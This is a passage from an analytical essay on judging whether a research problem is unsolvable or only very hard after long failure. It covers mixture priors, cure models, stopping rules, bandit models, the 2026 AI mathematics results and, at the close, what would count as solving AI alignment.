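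- relativisation (Baker, Gill and Solovay). Some arguments would work equally well if every computer could consult a device that instantly answered certain questions. With some such devices P equals NP, and with others it doesn't, so these arguments can't settle the matter.
- natural proofs (Razborov and Rudich). Many proofs that a task needs large circuits rely on a property that is common and easy to recognise, but that no task with small circuits has. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, this method can't succeed against circuits powerful enough to carry out cryptography.
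- algebrisation (Aaronson and Wigderson). This extends the first barrier to later arguments that had used algebra to get around it.

None of the barriers is evidence that P = NP. The natural-proofs barrier relies on cryptography that could not be secure if P equalled NP, so anyone who accepts its premise should already believe that P ≠ NP. That conjecture could still be true but unprovable, though *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) describes the barriers as giving only "a kind of limited independence", which has more to do with how specialists regard the problem than with formal logic.

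A barrier has the same effect on q as exhausting all the approaches it rules out, but nobody has to try them. In the example with q₀ = 20% and a 10% chance for each approach, exhausting six approaches raises q to 32%. If a theorem then rules out those six and four others that nobody has tried, q rises to 42%. If it rules out only the six, q stays at 32% even if the theorem explains why they failed, because we have already counted their failure.

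So a barrier raises q substantially if it rules out methods that had a good chance of working and that people had not yet exhausted. It mainly redirects work if those methods had already failed or had never looked promising. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (Hossenfelder, 2010) remarks that physicists both love and hate no-go theorems because they reduce the number of theories to consider.

Research on P versus NP has changed direction in this way several times. After the relativisation barrier, researchers tried to prove that certain problems need large circuits, until the natural-proofs barrier blocked most of their methods. Ketan Mulmuley's *On P vs. NP, Geometric Complexity Theory, Explicit Proofs* (2009) then set out a technique based on symmetry and argued that it avoids all the known barriers. Nobody has yet proved P ≠ NP this way, but the barriers gave Mulmuley a list of requirements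 that earlier researchers did not have.

Knowing these requirements can make the next attempt more promising even as q rises. With ten approaches exhausted or ruled out, q is 42%, and another approach of the same kind has a 5.8% chance of solving the problem. If researchers can use the barrier to discard flawed ideas early, so that one in five of the remaining ideas would work if the problem is solvable, the next approach has an 11.6% chance, compared with 8% for the first approach.

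## Telling an unsolvable problem from a very hard one

When a theorem rules out a method, researchers know why their attempts with it failed. Usually they have no such theorem, only a record of failure that would be the same whether the problem is unsolvable or needs more effort than anyone has yet made.

The running example starts with a 20% chance that the problem is unsolvable and a 26.7% chance that it is solvable but needs more than 1 million person-years. If 1 million person-years of work fail, the odds between these two cases stay at 3 to 4, because failure was certain in both and the Bayes factor is therefore 1. The probability that the problem is unsolvable still rises from 20% to 43%, but only because the failure rules out the possibility that the problem was solvable with that much work or less.

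The odds of 3 to 4 therefore come entirely from the prior. Someone who started with different odds could fit the same record equally well.

### Two priors that fit the same history

Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both use a mixture prior with a lower bound of 100 person-years. The pessimist starts with a one-in-three chance that the problem is unsolvable and spreads the other two-thirds over five factors of ten. The optimist starts with a one-in-fifteen chance and spreads the rest over seven factors of ten. Both therefore put 13.3% on each factor of ten, as in the running example, so they make identical predictions up to 10 million person-years.

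| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Initial probability of unsolvability, q₀ | 33% | 6.7% |
| Upper bound b (person-years) | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Chance that the problem is still open at 1 million | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| *After 1 million person-years of failure:* | | |
| Chance per doubling | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Chance of a solution between 1 million and 10 million | 29% | 29% |
| Chance of a solution between 10 million and 1 billion | 0% | 57% |
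| Probability of unsolvability | 71% | 14% |

Someone who starts out equally confident in the two priors should still be equally confident in them after 10 million person-years of failure. By then the pessimist is certain that there is no solution, while the optimist puts the probability at 20%. A more careful record of the failed work would not settle their disagreement, which is only about difficulties that nobody's effort has reached.

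### Failure to find a rival theory

Philosophers of science have discussed a similar problem. Physicists can't yet test string theory directly, but some trust it partly because nobody has found a good alternative. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) asked when such trust is justified. The research problem is to find a rival to a theory H that meets the same theoretical constraints and explains the same data but makes different predictions. The problem is unsolvable if no such rival exists.

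The argument has two steps:

- The fewer rivals H has, the more likely scientists are to find none. Failure to find one is therefore evidence that H has few rivals.
- Scientists can't always pick the right theory from several that fit the data. The fewer rivals H has, the more likely it is that H is the right one.

Dawid and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, failing to find a rival to a hypothesis H raises the probability that H agrees with all past and future observations. The two most important assumptions are that the failure is evidence about H only because it is evidence about how many rivals exist, and that the difficulty of the search is independent of that number. The result holds unless someone is certain that there are infinitely many rivals.

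The theorem doesn't show how much the probability rises. Dawid and colleagues acknowledged that failure is also evidence that the search is too difficult for present-day science, and that failure may support this explanation more strongly than it supports H.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that H has no rivals and, independently, a 50% chance that the search is hard. If rivals exist, scientists fail to find any in 20% of easy searches and 90% of hard ones. H has an 80% chance of being right if it has no rivals and a 20% chance if it has some. A failed search then raises the probability that H is right from 32% to 39%, but raises the probability that the search is hard from 50% to 72%.

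How much the failure supports H also depends on who was looking. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the absence of rivals* that the chance of an undiscovered rival theory depends on social and historical factors, such as how scientific communities are structured. If young physicists could only get jobs by working on string theory, the lack of alternatives would be weak evidence that none exist.

Menon (2018) is more sceptical in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*. By Dawid's summary, Menon objects that the argument can be significant only if people assign implausible prior probabilities to the number of rivals. Dawid (2021) replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field.

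That reply relies on the field's past. Dawid and colleagues suggested estimating how many rivals a new theory has by looking at similar theories. If earlier theories in the same research programme went on to make correct predictions, they probably had few rivals, and the new theory may have few too. Their examples included the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass. Physicists were confident in it from the 1980s because they thought no alternative could account for the data, and experiments found the Higgs particle in 2012.

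We can do something similar with research problems. We can't tell from one problem's history whether it is unsolvable or very hard, but we sometimes can from the histories of many similar problems.

### Cure models

Medical statisticians already have a method for this. After cancer treatment, some patients relapse and others never do. If a patient is still well when a study ends, doctors can't tell whether that patient is cured or would have relapsed later. A *cure model* estimates the proportion of cured patients, π, from the whole group. The proportion of patients who have not relapsed by time x is

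π + (1 − π) · S(x),

where S(x) is the chance that a patient who is not cured has still not relapsed by then. This is the same as the formula for the chance that a problem is still open after effort x, with π in place of q₀. But π is a frequency in a population, so we can estimate it from data, whereas q₀ is a credence about a single problem.

J. W. Boag used a model of this kind in 1949 to estimate the proportion of cancer patients that treatment had cured. Joseph Berkson and Robert Gage developed the idea in 1952, and in 1982 Vernon Farewell let the chance of cure depend on a patient's characteristics.

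The method works only if the study lasts long enough. As x increases, S(x) falls to zero and the curve flattens at π. In 1992, Ross Maller and Xian Zhou showed that the height of the curve at the end of a study gives a reliable estimate of π if the study continues past the latest time an uncured patient could relapse. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2024) explains that if the study ends sooner, the estimate is too high because it counts some uncured patients as cured. Adding patients to a study that is too short doesn't fix this.

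*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a trial of treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia. The trial followed one group of 261 patients for up to 7.3 years and recorded when each one relapsed, died or failed to respond to the initial treatment. The last of these events came at 4.6 years, after which the event-free survival curve stayed level at 33%. The best-fitting model put the proportion of long-term survivors at 32%. It also implied that only 0.2% of the other patients would have avoided all these events for 7.3 years, so almost nobody in the level part of the curve was likely to relapse later. With only the first year of data, the curve was still falling.

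Yuen and Musta point out that a few cancers return after 10 or 20 years, so a study can rarely rule out later relapses completely. They would consider a study long enough if, for example, less than 1% of uncured patients would relapse after it ended. But to use their test, researchers must draw on prior knowledge to choose a time after which a relapse is almost impossible. This time corresponds to the upper bound b.

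### What a plateau would look like for research problems

If the same effort were spent on each of a large set of problems that all follow the running example, 33% would still be open after 10 million person-years per problem and 20% after 100 million. The unsolvable problems make up 20% of the set, so the 33% still includes some solvable ones.

Between 9 million and 10 million person-years, the proportion of problems still open falls by only 0.6 percentage points. On an ordinary graph, the curve would look almost flat there and could easily be mistaken for a plateau, even though 40% of the problems still open at that point are solvable. On a logarithmic scale, the curve would fall in a straight line until 100 million person-years and then stop falling.

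We should therefore look for a curve that stays level while the effort on each problem doubles. At 10 million person-years, doubling the effort again should solve about 12 of every 100 problems still open. If it solved none, that would be strong evidence that most of them are unsolvable, or at least much harder than the prior allowed, provided the problems don't all depend on the same missing idea.

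Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a rule of thumb for deciding whether a medical study has lasted long enough. S(x) at the end of the study, divided by the proportion of all patients who have not yet had a relapse or other event, should be below 5%. In the leukaemia trial, this ratio was 0.6%. For the imaginary set of problems, it would be 50% after 10 million person-years and would not fall below 5% until about 87 million.

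Real data on research problems are much harder to interpret. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) used a list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia to estimate how many remained open at each age. The curve closely fitted an exponential with a half-life of about 100 years, which falls towards zero instead of levelling off. But the list includes only conjectures that people remembered, and the curve tracks years instead of effort. A curve that levelled off would have been just as hard to interpret, because mathematicians might have stopped working on the older problems.

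Mixing different kinds of problem can also mislead. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (2025) points out that a study long enough for a mixed group of patients may be too short for some of them. Similarly, a plateau in the number of problems solved from a long list might be weak evidence about the few that need the most work.

### The mathematics results of 2026

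Mathematics in 2026 provided something like a test we can rarely run, in which effort on a hundred famous problems increases several times over. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the AI risk researcher Damon Binder (writing as djbinder, 2026), ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. A passage quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) puts the number resolved from the top 300 over the year at 95, only seven of them by people working without AI.

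Of the top 100 problems, 32 have been resolved, so at most 68% can be unresolvable, however long people had failed to resolve them. The count for the top 300 gives the same limit. If people had judged from the long record of failure that each of the 100 had a 90% chance of being unresolvable, they would have expected at most about ten ever to be resolved.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the best-known problem on which progress had seemed out of reach. It states that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one vertical line. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of a weaker result, that no zeros lie beyond another line further to the right. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought this result was "complete science fiction". About six weeks later, Levent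 Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis using the company's Claude models.

This is good evidence against treating long failure as near-proof that a problem can't be solved. But the 68% is an upper limit, and the true share may be far lower. "Resolved" includes disproofs, so a problem on the list is unresolvable only in unusual cases, such as when it is independent of the axioms. Few mathematicians would have given the typical problem a 90% chance of being unresolvable.

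The limit is higher if we want proofs of the conjectures as stated. About a fifth of the AI results in the top 300 were counterexamples. If the same share of the 32 resolutions were counterexamples, mathematicians and AI systems proved about 26 of the statements, so up to 74% of the list could be impossible to prove.

The successes also don't make each of the remaining 68 problems look easier. Suppose all 100 problems were like the running example and had each received 100,000 person-years of work. About 33 of them would be unsolvable. Multiplying the effective effort by about 28 would solve 32 of the others, and the share of unsolvable problems among those still open would rise from 33% to 49%.

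How much we learn from a failure also depends on how much effort went into the attempt. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the October release, in which an OpenAI model had results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. Taken alone, this is consistent with up to 94% of the 4,000 being unsolvable. But each result used only about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. Failure after so little effort is weak evidence that a problem has no solution.

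### Problems without an exact test

We can learn much less from the mathematics results about problems nobody has stated precisely. In mathematics, people can often agree on what would count as a solution, and a computer can check a proposed proof. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set their AI agents to work on mathematics, lists 57,410 open problems, 1,939 of them stated in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. An agent can make many attempts at a problem stated in Lean without a person having to read each one.

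Proposed answers to the question of how the brain stores memories are hard to check. Researchers might disagree about whether an answer was complete, and testing it could take years of experiments. If laboratories could test only ten answers a year, having AI systems generate a million would not increase the effective effort a millionfold. Some loosely stated problems may also be ill-posed.

Even in mathematics, a person has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. For a loosely stated problem, writing a statement that captures what people want may be most of the work.

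So we can't use the 32% to estimate how many hard problems in general a similar advance would solve. The list contains only mathematical problems that many researchers found worth writing about. The results do show that a problem can resist many attempts and still have a solution just beyond the effort people have made. This could also be true of a vaguely stated problem, but we can't infer from these results how often it is.

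### What would tell the two apart

A proof of impossibility raises q to 100%, as long as its assumptions hold for every solution we would accept. Matiyasevich's proof did this for Hilbert's tenth problem.

A proof that a solution exists lowers q to zero, but the solution may still be very hard to find. For example, John Nash proved that the first player in the board game Hex can always win on a board with equal sides, whatever its size. His proof is by contradiction and doesn't show which moves win. An example from nature can also show that a physical problem is solvable. People knew from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before they could build an aeroplane.

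In the running example, after 1 million person-years of failure, a proof that a solution exists would raise the chance of success with each doubling of total effort from 8.6% to 15.1%.

Without a proof either way, the best evidence comes from a large jump in effective effort, because the optimist and the pessimist disagree about what it will achieve. Suppose someone finds both of their priors equally plausible after 1 million person-years of failure, and so puts the probability of unsolvability at 43%. New tools then raise the total to the equivalent of 100 million person-years. The optimist expected this increase to have a 57% chance of producing a solution, and the pessimist expected 29%. If no solution appears, the undecided person should raise the probability of unsolvability from 43% to 75%. Another 100,000 person-years of ordinary work without a solution would have raised it by only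 half a percentage point.

This assumes that the new tools cover the same range of difficulties as 99 million more person-years of varied work would have. If they only repeat one idea more quickly, they can exhaust that idea, but we learn little about the others.

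## What more work is worth and when to stop

A large increase in effort can help distinguish an unsolvable problem from a very hard one, but most people can add only a little to the total. To decide whether to continue, they need to know what the next person-year of work is worth. Most of its value usually comes from the chance that it solves the problem.

### The chance per unit

Before any work starts, the probability that D falls in the person-year just after x is (1 − q₀)/(x · ln(b/a)), for x between a and b. Once effort x has failed, we divide this by the probability that the problem would still be open. The result is the chance per unit:

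(1 − q₀) / (x · [q₀ · ln(b/a) + (1 − q₀) · ln(b/x)]).

If q₀ is zero, this reduces to 1/(x · ln(b/x)), the formula in Cotton-Barratt's essay for the Global Priorities Project. For any other q₀, it equals

1/(x · ln(b/x)) × (1 − q(x)),

which is the chance for a problem known to be solvable, multiplied by the current probability that this one is. After 10 million person-years of failure in the running example, a solvable problem has a 1 in 23 million chance of yielding to the next person-year. The probability that the problem is solvable has fallen to 40%, so the overall chance is 1 in 58 million.

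| Effort that has failed (person-years) | Chance per person-year if q₀ were 0 | Chance per person-year with q₀ = 20% | Chance per doubling with q₀ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 1,700 | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 11,500 | 1 in 15,000 | 4.6% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 92,000 | 1 in 127,000 | 5.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 690,000 | 1 in 1.04 million | 6.7% |
| 1 million | 1 in 4.6 million | 1 in 8.1 million | 8.6% |
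| 10 million | 1 in 23 million | 1 in 58 million | 12.0% |
| 50 million | 1 in 35 million | 1 in 207 million | 16.7% |

Without the point mass, the chance per person-year falls until b/e, or about 37 million person-years, and then rises, reaching 1 in 9.5 million at 90 million. It rises because under this model a solution is certain by 100 million person-years, so all the remaining probability has to fit into a shrinking range. With a 20% point mass, the chance at 90 million is 1 in 320 million and still falling, because by then the problem is almost certainly unsolvable.

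The point mass doesn't have to be large to prevent the late rise. The chance per unit falls throughout the range if q₀ is at least

1/(1 + ln(b/a)),

which is about 7% in the running example. With a q₀ of 2%, the chance would still turn upwards, at about 49 million person-years. A wider range of difficulties lowers the threshold.

The last two columns of the table move in opposite directions because each doubling takes as much work as everything before it. After 10 million person-years, a 12% chance of success takes another 10 million. The chance per person-year is the relevant figure for deciding whether to fund one more researcher. The chance per doubling is more useful for judging a programme as large as everything tried so far, or for forecasting a field that grows at a steady rate. If total effort doubles every ten years, the last column gives the chance of a solution in the next ten.

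### A stopping rule

Let V be the value of a solution and c the cost of a unit of effort. If nothing else is at stake, work should stop when

chance per unit × V < c.

If a solution is worth a million person-years of work, work in the running example should stop after about 96,000 person-years. Without the point mass, it would continue to about 154,000.

| Value of a solution (person-years) | Stop at, with q₀ = 20% | Probability of unsolvability at that point | Stop at, if q₀ were 0 |
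|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7,700 | 27% | 11,000 |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 33% | 154,000 |
| 10 million | 1.3 million | 44% | 2.8 million |
| 100 million | 20 million | 68% | never |

In the first three rows, work stops while the problem is still more likely than not to be solvable, because a solution, if there is one, will probably take too much work to find. For the problem worth a million person-years, there is a 40% chance at the outset that people will solve it before the stopping point, and a 40% chance that they will abandon it even though it is solvable.

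Working moderately past the best stopping point loses little, because near that point another person-year of work adds almost exactly one person-year of expected value. Stopping at 96,000 person-years gives an average net gain (the value of success minus the work done) of about 334,000 person-years. Someone who forgot the point mass and continued to 154,000 would gain about 327,000, or 2% less.

The rule has two exceptions. The first is at the start of a project. In the running example, the first 100 person-years have no chance of success, so anyone following the rule would never start. We have to ask whether the whole project is worthwhile, including those 100 person-years, and only after total effort reaches a should we use the rule.

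The rule can also fail if the chance per unit rises later. Suppose q₀ is zero and a solution is worth 33 million person-years. Under the rule, work would stop at about 21 million. But it is better to continue, because the solution is certain to arrive by 100 million and would take on average only about 30 million more. This can't happen when the chance per unit falls throughout, because if the next person-year isn't worthwhile, the ones after it are worth even less.

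### Cut-off beliefs in bandit models

Economists study similar decisions with *bandit* models, named after slot machines. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) describes a player who divides effort between a safe option, which pays s per unit of time, and a risky one, which is either good or bad. If the risky option is good, it pays out at random times, at an average rate λ, and is worth g per unit of time, where g is greater than s. If it is bad, it never pays anything. One example in the paper is a health authority choosing between an established drug and a new one that may not work.

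As the risky option keeps failing, the player's probability p that it is good falls. A single player should give up when p reaches

p* = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs),

where μ is the player's discount rate divided by λ. Someone who cared only about immediate payoffs would give up sooner, at s/g. If a good new drug is worth four times as much as the old one and μ is 0.1, the short-sighted cut-off is 25% and the best one is about 3%. The difference comes from the value of a success, which reveals that the new drug works and allows the authority to use it from then on.

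A research problem yields its reward only once, which is why Cotton-Barratt doubted, in a reply under his essay, that bandit models apply. Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, study a project with a single prize R. Each period of work costs cλ and has a chance λ of success if the project is good, and no chance if it is bad. It is efficient to stop when the probability that the project is good falls to c/R. This is our stopping rule with a constant chance of success for good projects.

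The bandit cut-off follows from the same reasoning if we count everything a success would make possible as part of its value. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, find the cut-off as the point where a player is indifferent between stopping forever and trying one last time. In their model, the chance of success per unit, if success is possible, stays the same, so the player stops at a fixed probability that the option is good. Under the running example's log-uniform prior, the chance of success per unit also falls as work continues, so no single value of q determines when to stop.

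Real researchers may stop at the wrong point even if they share the same beliefs. In Bergemann and Hege's model, an investor funds an entrepreneur, who could spend the money privately. The expected prize therefore has to cover both the investor's cost and a reward large enough to make honest work attractive. If the investor can see what the entrepreneur does but can't enforce a contract about it, funding stops when the probability of a good project falls to 2c/R, twice the efficient cut-off.

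When groups share results, each would prefer the others to pay for the experiments. With the drug figures above, ten cooperating health authorities should continue until the probability falls to about 0.3%. If they act separately and all behave in the same way, they give up at 3% in Keller and colleagues' model, as a single authority would. Renault and colleagues found that hiding results can have the opposite effect. When two players see each other's efforts but not the results, one may take the other's persistence as a sign of success and continue for longer.

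*Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) considers a project that may be impossible and whose results arrive only after a lag. In that case, failure so far is evidence only about work that has had time to produce a result, so x should leave out the most recent effort. Without a lag, the best policy is to spend at the full rate until the probability of feasibility falls to a cut-off. With a lag, a funder should sometimes slow down and then speed up again, because earlier work may already have succeeded.

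Their example is the search for planets around other stars. Several teams had looked since the 1970s without success when Didier Queloz began a PhD with Michel Mayor in 1992. The failures had made a discovery seem less likely but had also discouraged competitors. Mayor and Queloz announced their discovery in 1995.

In all these models, the method stays the same. In Kudinova (2023), the researcher can improve it while using it. Someone who starts with a low probability of success may then become more optimistic despite a lack of results, and need not give up.

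### Today's probability or a plan for giving up

For practical decisions, Cotton-Barratt advised people to use their best current estimate of the chance p that the problem is solvable. He wrote that the value of working on it is "exactly p times" what it would be if they were sure of a solution.

A reader of his essay replied with the example of an engineer who could win a prize for designing a bridge under harsh constraints. The engineer thinks there is a 25% chance that the bridge is possible, but expects to lower this below 10% after a certain amount of failed work. The reader argued that the value of trying has to account for the effort spent if the engineer reaches that point and gives up.

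To see who is right, suppose that if the bridge is possible, the work would take ten weeks on average, with the same chance of success each week. Suppose also that the prize is worth 100 weeks of the engineer's time. By Bergemann and Hege's rule, the engineer should give up when the probability that the bridge is possible falls to 10%, which happens after about eleven weeks.

If the engineer were sure that the bridge was possible, the attempt would be worth 100 − 10 = 90 weeks. Multiplying that by p, the 25% chance that the bridge is possible, gives 22.5 weeks. But the engineer plans to give up after eleven weeks, which leaves a one in six chance of success and an expected 9.9 weeks of work, so the attempt is worth about 6.8 weeks. The 22.5-week figure is more than three times the true value, mainly because it leaves out the eleven weeks of wasted work in the 75% of cases where the bridge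 is impossible.

Cotton-Barratt's advice works for deciding what to do next, as long as we multiply only the benefit by p and count the work in full. In the first week, the chance of success is about 25% × 10%, or 2.5%, so one week of work has an expected benefit worth 2.5 weeks. After eleven weeks of failure, the chance is about 1%, so the expected benefit of another week equals the work it takes. An engineer who repeats this calculation every week with the current probability will stop at the right time without planning it in advance.

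The plan matters if the engineer has to commit in advance. Suppose the competition requires equipment costing the equivalent of ten weeks' work. Entering looks worthwhile on the estimate of 22.5 weeks, but it isn't on the correct figure of 6.8. A plan is also necessary if the chance per unit might rise later, as it can when q₀ is very small.

The mistake is much smaller in the running example, where a solution is worth a million person-years. If the problem were certain to be solvable, the project would be worth about 448,000 person-years after costs. Multiplying that by 80% gives 358,000, while the correct value is 334,000. The mistake is smaller because the probability that the problem is unsolvable is lower than in the engineer's case, and because the cost of futile work is small compared with the value of a solution.

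### When someone else would find the solution anyway

So far we have treated V as the value of having a solution rather than never having one. If work will continue anyway, an extra person-year mostly brings the solution forward. In a field of 1,000 people, it does so by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours.

Cotton-Barratt set out this calculation in his later essay on cost-effectiveness. For a single funder who can either pay for research now or invest the money and pay next year, let B be the annual benefit of a solution and i the interest rate. Research now is worthwhile if

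k · B/x > i,

where k/x is the chance per unit, with effort measured in money. This is the same as the stopping rule if V = B/i, the value of receiving B every year forever. At an interest rate of 3%, a solution with an annual benefit of 30,000 person-years is therefore worth a million, and work should stop at 96,000. If the annual benefit later doubled, it would be worth resuming work and continuing to about 208,000. So "stop" sometimes means "wait until a solution is worth more".

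If other people fund most of the research and their spending grows steadily, Cotton-Barratt's approximation for the benefit of an extra dollar is

p · B / (R · ln(y/x)),

where R is the field's current annual spending, x its total spending so far and p the chance of success by the time the total reaches y. For nuclear fusion, he assumed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. This gives about $22 of benefit per dollar. He presented it as a rough illustration, and expected his modelling assumptions to introduce errors of perhaps a factor of two or three.

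This estimate is more sensitive to the chance of success than to the effort required. If the 50% chance required a ten-thousandfold increase in total spending instead of a hundredfold one, the benefit would fall from $22 to $11 per dollar. With a hundredfold increase but only a 5% chance of success, it would fall to $2.20. This is because the benefit is proportional to the chance that a solution exists at all but depends only on the logarithm of the effort required.

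### How much can tractability vary?

Thomas Kwa used a similar argument in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. *Tractability* here means the fraction of a problem we would expect to solve by doubling the resources spent on it. If success is all-or-nothing, tractability is the chance that doubling the resources solves the problem.

Kwa took a 10% chance of success per doubling of resources as typical. A problem ten times less tractable would have a 1% chance per doubling, so even a thousandfold increase in resources would bring only about a 10% chance of success. Kwa thought that most problems that can be solved in theory are easier than that, and gave the Riemann hypothesis and starting a Mars colony as examples. A problem ten times more tractable than average would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and such opportunities are rare.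 The tractability of most problems people seriously consider should therefore fall within a hundredfold range.

The mixture prior supports this for problems known to be solvable. The chance of solving such a problem during the next doubling of effort is ln 2/ln(b/x), where x is the effort so far and b is the upper bound, as long as at least one full doubling remains. The chance is 30% if the upper bound is ten times the effort so far, 10% if it is a thousand times, and 1.5% if it is 10²⁰ times.

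But we then have to multiply by 1 − q(x), which can be as small as we like. If the upper bound is a thousand times the effort so far, the chance per doubling falls below Kwa's lower limit of 1% once the probability of unsolvability passes 90%. When that probability is 99.9%, the chance per doubling is one in 10,000. Kwa recognised this exception.

Failed effort alone is unlikely to produce such a low figure. In the running example, the chance per doubling stays at or above 4% until the final doubling begins. A very low chance has to come from a high q₀, a much wider range of difficulties, or other evidence, such as a theorem that rules out most approaches.

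Kwa's other main exception is a problem with no plan of attack. He quoted the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that physicists at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity while he was there. Success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, but nobody knew how to begin. In the threshold model, effort so far on such a problem is well below a, so doubling it may have almost no chance of success even if the problem is solvable.

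Several readers suggested other ways the argument could fail. One pointed out that the even spread over doublings represents ignorance, so people who know how a problem works should use a different one. For example, when COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have produced a vaccine and distributed it to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a difference.

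Another exchange concerned a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. One side thought the chance of success in the next 100 hours was probably still above 1%, because the student might find a trick. The other thought it could easily be lower if the student had tried every method they knew and couldn't learn new ones. The first side then agreed that it could easily be below 1% for some kinds of problem, depending partly on whether the student could learn new material. The earlier models can explain the disagreement. The even spread over doublings assumes that further work keeps reaching new possibilities, but a student who has exhausted their approaches gains very little from more work on them. Even when new approaches keep coming, pursuing them may stop being worthwhile, as in Wu's model, where the solver generates only a finite number of approaches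 if hard problems are impossible.

A third objection was that a problem may be neglected because it is intractable. The reader who raised it had looked into adapting to extreme heat and found no organisations to fund. If experts have looked at a problem and decided not to work on it, their decision may be evidence of a high q or a high a. This evidence is missing from x, which counts only work done.

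So Kwa's argument is a good reason to distrust a claim that a solvable, well-understood problem is a thousand times less tractable than another. It is a much weaker reason when one of the problems might be impossible, because the whole difference could come from q.

### What it is worth to know that there is no solution

The stopping rule leaves out what we learn from failed work. Learning that a problem is unsolvable can be valuable if it leads people to do something else. For example, if people learned that research could not make AI safe, they could slow its development instead.

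For example, suppose that a water company has to choose between two options:

- keep a site free for a new treatment process that researchers are trying to invent. This is worth $100 million if the process is possible and nothing if it isn't.
- build a conventional plant on the site now, which is worth $50 million either way.

To keep the example simple, assume that researchers will find the process in time if it is possible.

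If the probability that the process is impossible is one third, waiting is worth $67 million on average, so the company should wait. If it could first find out for certain whether the process was possible, it would wait in two-thirds of cases and build in the other third, for an average value of ⅔ × 100 + ⅓ × 50 = $83 million. The company should be willing to pay up to about $17 million for the answer.

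| Probability that the process is impossible | Best choice without the answer | Value of learning the answer ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | wait | 0.5 |
| 20% | wait | 10 |
| 33% | wait | 17 |
| 50% | either | 25 |
| 80% | build | 10 |
| 99% | build | 0.5 |

The answer is worth most when the company has no clear preference between the options. If the company could not build a conventional plant instead, the answer would be worth nothing, however uncertain the answer was.

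A study that may not settle the question is worth less. Suppose a study has a 50% chance of proving the process impossible if it is impossible, and never gives a false proof. If the probability that the process is impossible is one third, the study has a one in six chance of finding a proof and saving the company from waiting for nothing. The study is therefore worth up to about $8 million.

The company usually learns much less from ordinary failed research. In the running example, after 100,000 person-years of failure, another 100 would raise the probability of unsolvability by only about 0.003 percentage points. This would not change the company's decision unless it was already almost indifferent. People who want to know whether a problem is solvable may therefore do better to look for an impossibility proof or test an assumption that many approaches share. Such work can be worth paying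 for even if it has no chance of producing a solution.

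## Applying the calculation to alignment research

*AI alignment* is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, or at least not to pursue goals that would do great harm. Researchers have worked on it for about 25 years and still don't know how much effort it will take to align a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any person. Some doubt that it is possible. The mixture prior therefore suits alignment, but the right q₀ depends on what we count as a solution.

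### What would count as a solution

People who discuss whether alignment is solvable may have any of these targets in mind:

- a guarantee for any superintelligence. The method has to keep working however capable the system becomes, and for every later version of it.
- one safe superintelligence. Developers need a single design they can trust, even if other designs remain dangerous.
- safe completion of one high-impact task. The system only has to be capable enough to reduce the danger from other AI systems, and to do so without causing a catastrophe itself.

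The essay *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* considers both ends of this list. It points out that a method that always works would also work for any limited task, but a limited system might be enough if it could, for example, do alignment research quickly and safely, improve cyberdefence or expose misbehaviour in other AIs. The alignment researcher Jan Leike and others knew of no method that would work at every level of capability, but thought people only need to align a system good enough to automate alignment research.

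Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the field, sets a low bar for alignment in his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, hosted on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website. He would accept an AGI that carried out one task that would stop anyone else from building a deadly AI, provided the AGI had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Relaxing the target can lower q₀ but never raise it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the guarantee is impossible. That 60% might include 40 percentage points where one particular design would still be safe, 18 where no superintelligence would be safe but a more limited system could complete the task, and 2 where nothing would work. This person's q₀ is 60% for the guarantee, 20% for one safe superintelligence and 2% for the task. Two people who give 60% and 2% may therefore differ only in what they mean by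 alignment.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Programmers can still write particular programs and prove that they stop. Similarly, a proof that nobody can guarantee the safety of every possible superintelligence might reveal little about whether someone could guarantee the safety of a particular design.

### From "trivial" to "impossible"

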